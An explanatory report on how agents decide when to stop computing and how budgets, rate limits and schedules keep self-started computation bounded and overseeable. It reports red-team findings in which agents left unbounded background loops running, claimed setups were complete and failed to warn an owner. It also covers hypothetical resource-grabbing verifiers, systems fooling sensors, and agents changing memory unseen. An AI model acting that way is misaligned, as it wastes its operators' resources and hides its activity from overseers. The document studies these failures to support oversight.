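Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asked whether this regress has an end. Suppose an agent can take either $100 or an amount set by a formula, which gives nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent knows the formula but not whether the number is prime. It can choose at once or try to compute the amount. If it is unsure whether its calculator can handle the number, it can also look for a better method. Each option for resolving an uncertainty brings a new uncertainty,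 with its own options for resolving it.

Lipman builds the agent's options in stages. He starts with the available actions, adds every procedure for choosing among them, then adds every procedure for choosing among those procedures, and so on. He looks for a *fixed point*, a set of options so complete that another stage would add nothing. An ordinary infinite sequence of stages may not reach one, because a procedure can draw on every stage and so belong to no single stage. Lipman proves that the sequence does reach a fixed point if it continues beyond infinity, in a sense that set theory makes precise. The set then contains every way of improving the decision, so the agent can take the option that looks best.

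The proof requires a limit on how much information one computation can use. Under stricter limits, including a maximum number of steps and finitely many possible results for each computation, an ordinary sequence is enough. A real computer with a time limit meets these conditions.

Lipman's result shows that a theory of limited reasoning can be consistent, but it doesn't provide a method for building an agent. The theorist, not the agent, constructs the set of options, and the proof doesn't show how to find that set. The theory also takes the agent's impressions of its options as given, even if those impressions are badly wrong.

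### Keeping the cost of control small

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, divide an agent's time among carrying out a solution, planning how to carry it out, and deciding how to split the time between those two. They stop the regress at this third level by having the agent choose the split with a short formula, which takes the same small amount of time to compute however hard the problem is.

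In the simplest case, the agent only has to decide when to stop. Suppose an answer is worth 1 − e^(−*kt*) after *t* seconds of work, and each second of delay costs *c*. The agent should stop when another second would add less than it costs, which happens at

*t* = ln(*k*/*c*)/*k*

With *k* at 0.1 and *c* at 0.04, the agent should work for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If each second of delay loses twice as much value, it should work for only 2.23 seconds, and the net value falls to 0.02. Horvitz and Breese allow a hundredth of a second for using the formula, which hardly matters in either case. Urgent decisions leave little time for a slower control calculation, which would cancel the whole gain if it took 5.8 seconds in the first case or 0.27 seconds in the second.

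Planning can save more time than it takes by making the later work faster. Suppose each second of planning adds 0.01 to *k*, and the agent wants an answer worth 95 percent of a complete one. Without planning, this takes about 30 seconds. The fastest split is 7.3 seconds of planning and 17.3 seconds of work, which saves about five seconds.

These formulas require the agent to know in advance how fast its work will progress and how much planning will help. Breese and Horvitz tested the approach in a companion study, *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks*, on programs that calculate probabilities. The benefit of optimising the split between planning and work depended on how quickly an answer lost value with delay.

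The stakes also limit how much checking is worthwhile. In the inbox example, perfect information about a new item is worth $0.20, so reading the item, deciding whether to read it, and any further deliberation about that decision must together cost less than $0.20.

### Choosing the program instead of the computation

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by changing what has to be optimal. Instead of requiring the best computation for each decision, they propose *bounded optimality*. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine could run would do better on average in its environment. In symbols, the best program is

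*l*\* = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**)

where *M* is the machine, **E** is the set of environments the agent may face, and *V* is the average value of what happens when *M* runs program *l*. The maximum is over all programs that *M* can run. A finite machine can hold only finitely many programs, so a best one exists. It might reason about its own computations or follow a fixed rule, whichever works better. The program doesn't have to justify itself while running, so the regress never starts.

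In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, an agent has three decision procedures, which take two, five and seven seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent has a known deadline of six seconds, the best program runs only the five-second procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds, running the two-second procedure and then the five-second one averages 0.25, while running the seven-second procedure alone averages 0.21. The designer can calculate this beforehand, so the agent never has to consider how long to think.

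A designer who knows nothing about the deadlines can have the agent run the best program for a very short deadline, then the best program for a deadline twice as long, and keep doubling. When the deadline arrives, the agent uses the best answer so far. On a machine four times as fast, this method does at least as well as a program built for the actual deadlines.

Bounded optimality moves the problem to the designer, who must decide how long to look for a better program, but this work is spread over every decision the agent will make. For example, a designer can work out the 93-minute interval for the inbox once and then use it about 15 times a day. Russell and Subramanian prove their results only for simple programs facing a series of separate decisions, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve in larger classes of programs.

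### What the hardness results rule out

Finding the best sequence of computations can be very hard even when the agent has complete information about what each one might achieve. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, prove that three problems of this kind are *NP-hard*. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for a large family of scheduling, packing and routing problems for which nobody has found one. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

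In Conitzer and Sandholm's first problem, an agent divides its time among several tasks. For example, a newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each. With five hours, the best plan spends three on the first city and two on the second, and saves 2.5 units. With six hours, the best plan spends all six on the third city and saves 4, so the company can't find it by extending the five-hour plan. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the general problem is NP-hard.

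The second problem is choosing which options to investigate. In one example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at one of three sites, but has time for only some of the available tests. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, because copper is worth less than silver and couldn't change its choice. Otherwise it should test for copper. Choosing which options to investigate is NP-hard even if the agent can test each option only once and every option is worth −1, 0 or 1.

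In the third problem, an agent has to identify its situation. For example, a robot at the edge of a gap needs to know whether it faces a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it has time for only one test, it should find out whether it is inside a building, but if it has time for two, it should first drop something into the gap and listen. The best first test depends on how many tests the agent has time for. The general version of this problem is *PSPACE-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, including all the NP problems.

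These results rule out a fast method that always finds the best checks, unless fast methods also exist for those other problems, but they still allow fast rules that usually do well and exact methods for easier cases. The newspaper problem, for example, becomes easy if each extra hour in a city saves less than the one before. For a single inbox item, the agent only has to compare *p* with two limits. Conitzer and Sandholm say their results are not an argument against metareasoning. But a developer who uses a fast rule can't assume it will be close to the best in every case.

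### A cheap rule for deciding when to plan

Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, study an agent that chooses at every step between improving its plan and acting on it. They prove that making this choice optimally is at most polynomially harder than running the planning program to completion. However, their method may have to solve the whole planning problem before it can determine whether planning is worthwhile, and it needs to know in advance how the planning program will progress. The agent would then also have to decide how much time to spend on this extra work, which Lin and colleagues conclude leads to an infinite regress.

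They therefore tested a rule that takes little computation. It assumes that the next round of planning will improve the agent's estimates by no more than the last round did. The rule estimates the value of one more round and ignores any after that. In the tests, an agent crossed a windy grid of 100 by 100 squares. The third column of the table gives the cost of the agent's starting plan as a multiple of the lowest possible cost, which shows how much the plan could be improved.

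| Grid | What happens when the agent stops to plan | Room for improvement | How the rule did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady costs | It stays where it is | 10.5 to 11.3 times | Beat every simpler method |
| Expensive start | It stays, but planning costs ten times as much on the first square | 8.6 times | Moved off the first square before planning further |
| Adverse wind | The wind usually carries it away from the goal | 3.8 times | Gained little |
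| Adverse wind with a way back | The wind carries it away, but it can recover | 1.8 times | Did much better than without the way back |

On the grid with steady costs, the rule beat simpler methods, even ones tuned to the test. On the grid with adverse wind and no way back, planning for one to three rounds at the start and then just acting was close to the best method. The rule sometimes planned for too long there and got stuck.

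When Lin and colleagues extended the rule to predict several rounds of planning instead of one, errors accumulated and the rule performed poorly. Replacing the one-step assumption therefore works only if the agent can predict its later computations reasonably well.

### Doubts about a finished goal

An agent with a good rule for choosing computations might still never stop checking because of its goal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even a modest goal can lead an agent to use unlimited resources. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of his chapter on such failures, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can still become slightly more certain that there are ten, since a sensor might be faulty or a memory false. Becoming more certain has some value for the agent and stopping has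 none, so it keeps checking and may take over more resources to check better.

Bostrom's argument depends on the assumption that checking uses up nothing the agent values. Suppose instead that each check costs $0.10. An assistant finishes a task and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it failed. An undetected failure would cost $1,000, but the assistant can fix any failure it finds. Each check that finds nothing wrong halves the probability of failure, so a check is worth about half the current probability multiplied by $1,000.

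| Check | Doubt beforehand | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | $50 |
| 2nd | 5% | $25 |
| 5th | 0.6% | $3.13 |
| 9th | 0.04% | $0.20 |
| 10th | 0.02% | $0.098 |

The tenth check is worth slightly less than it costs, so the assistant stops after nine, having spent $0.90. Some doubt remains, but too little to be worth reducing. If *p* is the initial doubt, *L* the loss from an undetected failure and *c* the price of a check, the number of checks is log₂(*pL*/(2*c*)), rounded up. Making the loss a million times larger, $1 billion, adds only 20 checks and brings the total spent to $2.90.

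The one-step rule is safe here because each check is worth less than the one before. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy stops if the one-step rule would stop both now and in every situation the agent could reach by computing further.

### When the agent doesn't count the cost

The assistant stops only because it counts the price of each check. If it counts one cent of every ten, perhaps because its user pays the rest, it runs 13 checks instead of nine. If it ignores 99.9 percent of the price, it runs 19. But if someone else pays for everything and the assistant gives that person's money no weight, every check has some positive value, so the assistant never stops.

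The same thing can happen if a developer leaves the cost of computation out of the agent's objective, because an agent rewarded only for completing the task has no reason to save tokens. A penalty for using tokens, like the one De Sabbata and colleagues included in their training reward, gives it one. Other goals can also limit the checking, since time spent verifying one task delays the next. A deadline can limit it too. If a report is useful only at noon, checking it afterward can't lead to a useful correction.

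If the stakes are unbounded, checking can go on forever even when the agent accounts for all the downsides of checking. Suppose that every time the assistant's doubt halves, it thinks of a possible failure that would do twice as much harm. Each check is then still worth $50, so the assistant never stops. Hay and colleagues' proof that the best policy eventually stops assumes bounded utilities, so it doesn't cover this case.

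Such a pattern can arise from ordinary rules of probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses a related problem, which he named "Pascal's Mugging", in *Pascal's Muggle*. On a standard view, more complex hypotheses are less likely. One that takes 20 bits to specify starts with a probability of about one in a million. But a short description can refer to an enormous loss, so the imagined harm can grow much faster than its probability falls. A developer can prevent this by capping the loss that the agent considers.

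*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) discusses a broader remedy, *mild optimisation*, which means designing an agent to pursue its goal without trying as hard as possible. One simple version would tell the assistant to stop once it is 99.9 percent sure of success. It would then stop after seven checks, even if further checks used no resources. However, this target doesn't limit what the agent may do to become that sure, so the agent could still meet it in a wasteful or harmful way. Taylor has also proposed the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from, say, the best tenth of a set of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one. Because people rarely recheck a finished task thousands of times, a quantilizer that draws on human behaviour would rarely do so either.

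### When another check adds nothing

The stopping calculation depends on every check halving the doubt. But a language model often makes the same errors each time it repeats a check, such as rereading an email, so later checks may reduce the doubt by less than half.

Suppose that one percentage point of the original 10 percent doubt comes from failures that this kind of check can't detect, and that each check halves the rest. After nine checks, the doubt should be about 1 percent, and further checks will barely lower it. An assistant that treats the checks as independent will still stop after nine, but it will estimate the doubt at 0.02 percent, about a fiftieth of the true figure. It will therefore put the expected loss at 20 cents when it is about $10.

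Shared errors can also keep an agent checking forever. If the assistant correctly estimates the remaining doubt at 1 percent but thinks another check would halve it, it will value every repeat at $5 and never stop. An assistant that must be 99.9 percent sure will also check forever if it estimates its doubt correctly, because more checks can't make it that sure. Lin and colleagues found a similar error in a version of their planning rule that treated changes in its estimates for different actions as independent. It tended to overestimate the value of further planning and did worse than a version that assumed the estimates moved together.

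Adding sensors doesn't necessarily help. Taylor and colleagues describe a system trained to put food in a room, with a camera, a scale and a person checking that the food is there. An object that looks and weighs about the same as a sandwich could fool all three. More elaborate sensors would be harder to fool, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that this approach would work for highly capable systems, which might find ways to fool all the sensors at once.

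After nine clean checks, the assistant would do better to try a different kind of check, such as asking the user whether the result is what they wanted. If the question would halve the remaining 1 percent doubt, it is worth $5, which is more than the $4 of the user's attention it takes. Running the old check a tenth time costs $0.10 and is worth less than $0.09.

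## How can the computation an agent starts on its own be capped?

A *budget* limits the computation an agent may use in a run or over a period. An ordinary program can enforce it without relying on the agent's judgement, so it still works when a stopping rule fails because the agent misjudges how useful its checks are or ignores how much computation they use.

### Loops that nobody ended

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave twenty researchers two weeks to look for weaknesses in agents running on OpenClaw. The agents had email accounts, permanent storage and permission to run commands on a server. The researchers tried several times to make the agents waste computation.

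One agent, asked to watch its files until nothing changed, sensibly stopped after about three minutes. When asked to monitor a single file, however, the same agent started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. It could list the problems that ten such monitors would cause, but it left the two programs running. In the longest case, two agents kept replying to each other for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. One of them also scheduled a job that would check for new messages indefinitely.

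Sixty thousand tokens is not much, since a single OpenClaw heartbeat with a full conversation history can use 100,000. The duration is more worrying, because the loop had no built-in end and would have lasted just as long with a task that used more tokens. The researchers deliberately provoked these loops, so the cases don't show how often agents start them unprompted. The agents rarely used heartbeats or scheduled jobs to pursue goals unless someone told them to, perhaps partly because the scheduling software often failed.

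The background programs were ordinary scripts, which can run without calling a language model, so a token limit alone would not stop them. In another case, ten large emails from someone other than the owner put a mail server out of service, and the agent did not warn the owner. A budget therefore has to cover processor time and storage as well as tokens.

### What each kind of limit guarantees

An operator can limit how often an agent runs, how much computation it uses, or how long its tasks last. Many agents can also start other agents, called *sub-agents*, to do part of the work, and these need a limit too.

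| Limit | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum interval | A maximum number of runs in any period | How much each run uses |
| Cap per run | A maximum for any single run | How many runs there are |
| Cap per period | A maximum for each day or week | Heavy use just before and just after a new period starts |
| Expiry date | A forgotten task ends | How much it uses before then |
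| Limit on pending tasks | Schedules can't pile up without end | How often each task runs |
| Budget shared with sub-agents | Delegating work doesn't enlarge the budget | How the agents divide it |

All of these assume that the agent can't change the limit itself.

Limits that each look modest can together allow a lot of spending. An agent with a minimum interval of five minutes can run 288 times a day. If each run may cost up to $0.50, the agent can spend $144 a day. If each run can also start ten sub-agents with their own $0.50 caps, the maximum rises to $1,584 a day. An operator who wants to limit total spending should therefore cap it directly.

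### Token buckets

Network engineers limit traffic with a *token bucket*. Its tokens are permits to send data, unrelated to a language model's tokens. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and refills at a steady rate *r*. Sending data removes tokens, and a sender without enough tokens has to wait.

An agent's bucket can hold dollars instead. Everything the agent spends in a period was either in the bucket at the start, which is at most *b*, or arrived during the period, which is at most *rt* for a period of length *t*. Its spending in any period is therefore at most

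*b* + *rt*

With a $2 bucket that refills at $4 a day, the agent can spend at most $30 in any week, $6 in any day and $2.17 in any hour. The faulty mailing list that cost the email assistant $200 in an hour would have cost at most $2.17 in that hour, enough for 21 checks.

The refill rate determines long-run spending, and the size of the bucket determines how large a burst can be. After a burst empties the bucket, the assistant can still afford a ten-cent check every 36 minutes. The best interval for checking the inbox is 93 minutes, so an empty bucket would hardly affect ordinary polling.

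According to *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a network can delay data that exceeds the limit, drop it, or mark it, often so that it travels at lower priority. An agent can similarly postpone a check until the bucket refills, skip it if a later check will cover the same mail, or give it to a model that uses less computation.

### Spending two budgets in a row

A daily allowance that refills at midnight is simpler than a token bucket, but it gives a weaker guarantee. With $4 a day, an agent could spend $4 just before midnight and another $4 just after.

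Designers of real-time systems, which control equipment such as engines and aircraft, faced the same problem with processor time. These systems must finish regular jobs by fixed deadlines while also handling irregular requests. The usual solution is a *server*, a task that handles the irregular requests within a fixed budget of processor time per period. Sprunt, Sha and Lehoczky compare several kinds of server in *Scheduling Sporadic and Aperiodic Events in a Hard Real-Time System* (1989).

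| Server | What happens to unused budget | When it refills | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling | The server loses it if no request is waiting | At the start of each period | A request that just misses the server waits for the next period |
| Deferrable | The server keeps it for the rest of the period | At the start of each period | It can spend two budgets in a row |
| Sporadic | The server keeps it until a request comes | One period after the server starts using it | It may respond more slowly after heavy use |

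A *deferrable server* can handle a request as soon as it arrives, if it has budget left. But it can also use its whole budget at the end of one period and the next period's budget immediately after. Kökten, Parmer and Brandenburg call this a "double hit" in *SPR*. Other tasks may then miss their deadlines, even though the server stays within its budget in each period.

The *sporadic server*, which Sprunt and colleagues introduced, prevents this by restoring only the budget it has used, one period after that use began. In one of their examples, a low-priority task needs three units of processor time before its deadline. A deferrable server with a budget of two units every five leaves the task only two. A sporadic server of the same size leaves the task three, but completes two of the four irregular requests three time units later than the deferrable server does.

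Sprunt and colleagues argue that a sporadic server never delays other tasks more than a regular task with the same budget and period would. If the server uses none of its budget, it behaves like a regular task that starts late, which can't make the others wait longer. If it uses the whole budget, it behaves like a regular task that starts on time. If it uses part of the budget, it behaves like two smaller tasks, one that starts on time and one that starts late.

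An agent's budget can work similarly if each dollar returns 24 hours after the agent spends it. With a $4 budget, the agent can then spend no more than $4 in any 24-hour period. But if it spends everything at nine in the morning, it can do nothing until nine the next day, whereas a token bucket starts refilling at once.

### What happens when a run goes over budget

An agent usually can't know what a run will cost until it ends. One solution is to let a run start whenever the bucket isn't empty, cap the cost of each run at *m*, and deduct any overspending from later refills. If runs happen one at a time, spending in any period is at most *b* + *rt* + *m*. With a cap of $0.50 per run, the weekly maximum in the example rises from $30 to $30.50.

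The guarantee would fail if the debt were written off. A bucket that refills at $4 a day gains a cent every 3.6 minutes. If one cent is enough to start a $0.50 run, and the balance is then reset to zero instead of going negative, the agent can spend $200 a day.

POSIX, a widely used standard for operating systems, had a related flaw in its version of the sporadic server. Stanovich, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Defects of the POSIX Sporadic Server and How to Correct Them*, found that it did not count small overruns against a task's budget but later refilled the full amount used, including the overrun. In their example, a task with a budget of four units uses two, then uses three more although only two remain, and later gets all five back. By repeating this with its budget split into small pieces, a task could take almost all of the processor's time, however small its official budget.

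A flaw in the original 1989 server's refill rules also let a task use more time than the matching regular task, so the argument above holds only for a corrected version. In the correction by Stanovich and colleagues, the refills always add up to the original budget, so an overrun can't enlarge it.

### Caps and internal prices

A cap limits the total computation an agent uses but doesn't help it choose which checks to run. The agent can choose by subtracting an *internal price* from the expected benefit of each check, though this doesn't limit the total.

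Suppose the operator of the inbox assistant wants about 10 checks a day instead of the 15 or 16 that the square-root formula gives. The operator can cap the number at 10, or have the assistant treat each check as costing $0.24 instead of $0.10, which lengthens the formula's interval to 2.4 hours and also gives 10 checks a day. The two methods give different results when conditions change. The table shows what happens if the number of items needing action rises from two a day to eight and the assistant notices the increase.

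| | Cap of 10 checks a day | Internal price of $0.24 a check |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a day | 10 | 20 |
| Actual spending on checks | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Cost of delay | $9.60 | $4.80 |

With the internal price, the assistant spends an extra $1.00 and avoids $4.80 in delay costs. But its spending now depends on its own estimates. If it overestimated the rate of important mail a hundredfold, it would run 100 checks a day for $10, and a larger overestimate would make it spend even more.

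Using both methods helps because the penalty for computation guides ordinary choices and the cap limits the damage from a bad estimate. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines them in ProAct, an agent that prepares for a user's future requests. ProAct has a computation budget for each idle period, and its objective penalizes the computation it uses. An operator could also raise the penalty as the budget runs down, so that the agent saves its last checks for the most valuable uses.

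### A reserve for urgent events

A cap can block an important check because earlier, trivial ones used up the budget. Suppose the email assistant wakes for every message and has an allowance of $4 a day, enough for 40 checks. A burst of 40 newsletters uses it up by ten in the morning. A message then arrives about a fault that costs $100 an hour. The assistant won't read it until the allowance resets at midnight, 14 hours later, and the delay costs $1,400.

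A token bucket with the same refill rate would cut the wait to at most 36 minutes if the urgent message goes to the front of the queue. A *reserve* could remove the wait entirely. If the operator sets aside $1 of the $4 for fault reports, newsletters can use only the other $3, and the assistant can always afford ten checks of urgent messages.

A reserve needs a limit on how often requests arrive. Sprunt and colleagues point out that no system can guarantee a deadline for irregular requests unless they are separated by a minimum time. To make the guarantee, they give the urgent task its own high-priority server and require that its requests come no more often than the server's budget refills. In the email example, the eleventh fault report in a day would not be guaranteed a check.

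The assistant must also recognise an urgent message before spending computation on reading it. It can do this with little computation by using a separate address for fault reports or a rule about trusted senders. If anyone can mark a message as urgent, a flood of false alarms can exhaust the reserve too.

A reserve can also protect ordinary work from urgent work. According to Stanovich and colleagues, Linux by default lets real-time programs use at most 950 milliseconds of each second. The rest is available to other programs, so a runaway real-time program can't lock up the machine. An agent's operator could likewise reserve part of a shared allowance for the user's requests and bar the agent from using it for computation it starts on its own.

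Having too many separate budgets can cause delays, because tracking them takes computation. Kökten and colleagues show that refilling many budgets at once can delay urgent tasks, and they designed a scheduler that handles at most two each time it runs.

### Claude Code's scheduler

Claude Code combines several of these limits. A task that sets its own wake-up times can choose a delay of one minute to one hour and has a single fallback wake-up.

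Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes two further limits. A repeating task runs one last time and expires seven days after it is created, and a session can hold at most 50 scheduled tasks.

These limits still allow a wide range of costs. Over seven days, a task that always waits an hour runs about 168 times, and one that always waits a minute could run up to 10,080 times. At ten cents a run, the first costs about $17 and the second up to about $1,000. Fifty tasks repeating every minute would come due 72,000 times a day, but a session completes runs one at a time and doesn't make up missed ones. If each run takes 30 seconds, the session can complete at most 2,880 a day, for $288. The scheduler limits times and numbers of tasks, so an operator who wants a dollar limit has to set it elsewhere.

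The seven-day expiry also doesn't cover *routines*, which are scheduled tasks that run on Anthropic's computers at most once an hour. According to Anthropic's guide to repeating tasks, *Loop engineering* (2026), a routine continues until the user turns it off. At ten cents a run, a forgotten hourly routine would cost about $876 a year.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that developers who build agents with Anthropic's toolkit can limit an agent's spending in dollars and its number of *turns*. In each turn, the model uses tools and receives the results. Neither limit applies by default. Sub-agents' spending counts towards the dollar limit. Once spending reaches that limit, the agent can't start any more sub-agents, and the software stops those still running in the background.

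The turn limit is weaker when messages keep arriving. If the agent reaches the limit while a message is waiting, the software starts afresh on that message and resets the turn count to zero, so a burst of messages could bring the total number of turns far above the limit.

Claude Code can also work towards a goal instead of repeating a task at intervals. Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model checks whether the user's condition is met and sends the agent back to work if it isn't. This prevents the agent from giving up early, but it needs another limit in case the condition is impossible to meet. Anthropic recommends including a maximum in the request, such as five attempts. It also advises users to test large jobs on a small sample first, since some workflows can start hundreds of agents.

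### Preparing during idle time

An agent can also use idle time to prepare for what its user may want next, but this work uses the same budget as its checks. Eric Horvitz, who described LookOut, called this *continual computation*. If two possible requests would take equally long to answer, the agent should prepare for the likelier one first. A second of work on a request with a 60 percent chance saves 0.6 seconds of waiting on average, compared with 0.3 seconds for a request with a 30 percent chance. The expected saving must also exceed the cost of preparing, so preparation that costs $0.50 and would save the user $2 is worthwhile only if the chance that the user needs it is above 25 percent.

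In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on language models. They split mathematics problems into background information and a question. The models first saw only the background and wrote down inferences that might be useful, then received the question. With this preparation, they reached the same accuracy using about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived.

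The total saving depends on how many questions share the same background. With ten questions, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5, counting a token used while the user waits as ten times as expensive as one used beforehand. The saving also depends on this price ratio. Suppose preparation uses four times as many tokens as answering one question from scratch, and then cuts the tokens needed for each answer by 80 percent. At the ten-to-one ratio, preparation breaks even with a 50 percent chance of a single question. If all tokens cost the same, it takes five questions to break even. An agent working overnight, with nobody waiting for the answer, is closer to equal token costs.

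Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background. Combining five sets of preparatory notes generally worked better than combining ten. When models could use many tokens after the question arrived, those without preparation sometimes did slightly better, perhaps because the notes contained irrelevant material.

### Diminishing returns from preparation

ProAct chooses what to prepare by predicting what the user will need next. It scores each prediction on relevance, timeliness, how much the agent still has to learn, and how much the work would add to what it has stored. It researches only the predictions that score above a threshold. Hu and colleagues compared it with two alternatives in 200 simulated conversations, in which a language model played a user asking a series of questions.

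| | No preparation | Preparation without predictions | ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges needed to cover all essential points | 8.11 | 8.04 | 6.91 |
| Questions the user had to ask | 9.14 | 9.04 | 8.08 |
| Unsupported claims | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Extra tokens per conversation | 0 | 69,800 | 111,800 |

Preparation without predictions used most of the extra tokens but brought little benefit. At Claude Opus 5.5's input price of $4 per million tokens, it would cost about $2.80 for each question it saved the user, compared with about $0.42 for ProAct. These are minimum figures, because output tokens cost more than input tokens. Whether saving a question is worth $0.42 depends on how much effort the question takes. The user and the scenarios were artificial, and Hu and colleagues designed the scenarios so that many needs would be predictable.

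In a further test on 50 of the conversations, the researchers varied ProAct's search budget from 4 to 16. As the budget grew, the share of predictable needs it anticipated rose from 25 to 43 percent and token use rose steadily, but the number of questions users had to ask levelled off or fluctuated. Once the agent had covered the main needs, further searches tended to address less important or later ones.

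Correct predictions didn't always help, either. In the main test, ProAct anticipated at least one need in 192 of 200 conversations, but in 82 of those 192 the user asked no fewer questions. In six conversations, ProAct covered fewer essential points than the agent without preparation. In one of these six, about museum conservation, it met only 7 of the user's 14 needs, while the agent without preparation met all 14. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prepared material crowded out the answers the user had asked for.

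These results are a reason to give preparation the lowest priority in an agent's budget. With a token bucket, the agent could prepare only when the bucket is full, since further refills would otherwise be lost. The inbox assistant's regular checks use about $1.55 of its $4 daily refill, which leaves up to $2.45 for preparation. The operator still pays for this computation, so each piece of preparation should also pass the internal-price test.

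## Can people predict and oversee an agent that chooses its own schedule?

A budget limits how much computation an agent can use, but its *overseer*, the person or organisation responsible for watching, correcting and stopping it, needs to know more than that limit. An overseer should be able to predict when the agent will run and how much computation it will use, tell what its silence means, and stop it. How far this is possible depends on whether the agent runs at fixed times, in response to outside events, or at times it chooses itself.

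### Four tests of a schedule

| Question | Fixed times | Outside events | Self-chosen times |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will the agent run? | At times known in advance | Whenever certain things happen | At the next time it announces, then unknown |
| How much will it use? | Known number of runs, unknown length | No maximum without a rate limit | Anything its minimum interval and budget allow |
| What does silence mean? | A missing report reveals a failure | A quiet source or a broken connection | A missed wake-up reveals a failure, if the overseer knew when it was due |
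| Will it stop when told? | Yes, if the operator turns off the clock | Yes, if the operator disconnects every source | Yes, if the operator cancels the next wake-up and blocks new ones |

Even a fixed schedule shows only when an agent will wake, not what it will do. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten people who had built or modified AI companions, which are agents meant to act as friends or partners. One had programmed her agent's wake-ups. After one of them, the agent searched the website of a school she had once mentioned regretting not attending, though she hadn't asked it to.

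### The case for the clock

Engineers who build control systems for cars, trains and aircraft have long debated the same choice, between *time-triggered* systems, which start every activity at times set by a clock, and *event-triggered* systems, which start an activity when something changes. Hermann Kopetz, a computer scientist in Vienna, favours time-triggered systems. *TTP* (Kopetz and Grünsteidl, 1994) describes them as less flexible but easier to analyse and test.

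The elevators in a tall building can have an event-triggered controller, which responds to each press of a call button, or a time-triggered one, which reads all the buttons once a second and then makes a new plan. The event-triggered controller responds sooner when calls are rare, but the time-triggered one has less overhead and gives more predictable service when calls are frequent. The event-triggered controller also needs separate protection against being overloaded by button presses, which cannot overload the time-triggered one.

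A clock also makes failures easier to detect. If every computer in a network has a schedule of when each message is due, a receiver can detect a missing message as soon as that time has passed. *The Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz and Bauer) adds independent guardians, which compare each computer's behaviour with its known timing. Guardians protect the network from a "babbling idiot", a faulty computer that keeps sending and blocks a shared channel. *On the testability of distributed real-time systems* (Schütz, 1991) compared the two designs and found that the time-triggered one did better on test coverage and on how well testers can observe and control the system.

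These advantages only partly carry over to language-model agents. Kopetz (2002), in *Time-Triggered Real-Time Computing*, assumes that designers know the longest time each task can take, but an agent's run may last seconds or hours. Capping the length of each run helps. An agent that wakes every half hour for at most five minutes works at most four hours a day. Kopetz (2013) points out that timing guarantees also require a closed system with a known number of clients. An email assistant is not a closed system, because anyone can write to it.

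A more serious difference is that Kopetz and Grünsteidl's design assumes a faulty computer sends either correct results or nothing, whereas a language model can report on time that nothing needs attention when something does. A report that arrives on time therefore shows that the agent ran, but not that it noticed everything, and there may be no record of what it missed.

### Adding a sign of life

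An event-driven agent can gain much of this predictability from a rate limit and a *sign of life*, a short message it sends at regular intervals even when nothing has happened. The rate limit caps the number of runs, and a missing sign of life reveals a failure. The overseer still can't know in advance when the agent will run.

Engineers also combine the two designs. *The Time-Triggered Ethernet (TTE) Design* (Kopetz, Ademaj and colleagues, 2005) describes a network that carries both time-critical and ordinary traffic. *A Group Membership Protocol for Communication Systems* (Rosset, Souto and Vasques) describes a way for computers on networks that mix fixed and flexible schedules to keep track of which others are working. When nothing is changing, the protocol uses only two bits per computer in each communication cycle, and it removes a faulty computer within two cycles.

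An overseer has to decide how many missing signals justify an alarm. Suppose an agent sends a signal every hour to show that it is still running, and the network loses 1 percent of these signals at random. Raising an alarm after one missing signal would produce a false alarm about every four days. Waiting for two in a row would reduce that to about one every 14 months, but a real failure could go unnoticed for up to two hours.

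Like the backstop timer, the signal may continue after the language model has stopped working. The overseer can therefore combine an hourly signal from an ordinary program with a report from each run that the timer starts.

A silent agent may also have been working. Feng and colleagues examined the code and instructions of 12 open-source projects but did not run them. They found that OpenClaw has an optional job that consolidates memories without notifying the user. Another assistant, Sentient, can revise its stored description of the user while the user is away. The user might notice only that the agent's answers had changed. Any signal that an agent is still running should therefore include how many runs have taken place and what they changed.

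### One step ahead

An agent that chooses its own schedule becomes more predictable if it announces each wake-up and the reason for it, as Claude Code does. For example, if the agent says it will check in 20 minutes because a software build should finish by then, the overseer can expect that run and investigate if it doesn't happen. A guardian program could also use the announced time to block runs that start too early.

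The announcement covers only the next run, because the agent will set later times using information it doesn't have yet. Claude Code can choose a delay of one minute to one hour between runs. If it announces that the next run is in 20 minutes, the second run could come between 21 and 80 minutes from now, and the tenth between 29 minutes and 9 hours 20 minutes from now. An overseer who needs to predict later runs has to restrict the agent's choice. For example, the agent could commit each morning to a list of times and record a reason whenever it departs from the list.

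A stated reason for waiting is most useful when an overseer can test it. The overseer can look up whether a build was running, but can do little with "nothing seems urgent". The model also writes the reason, so the stated reason may not be what caused the delay.

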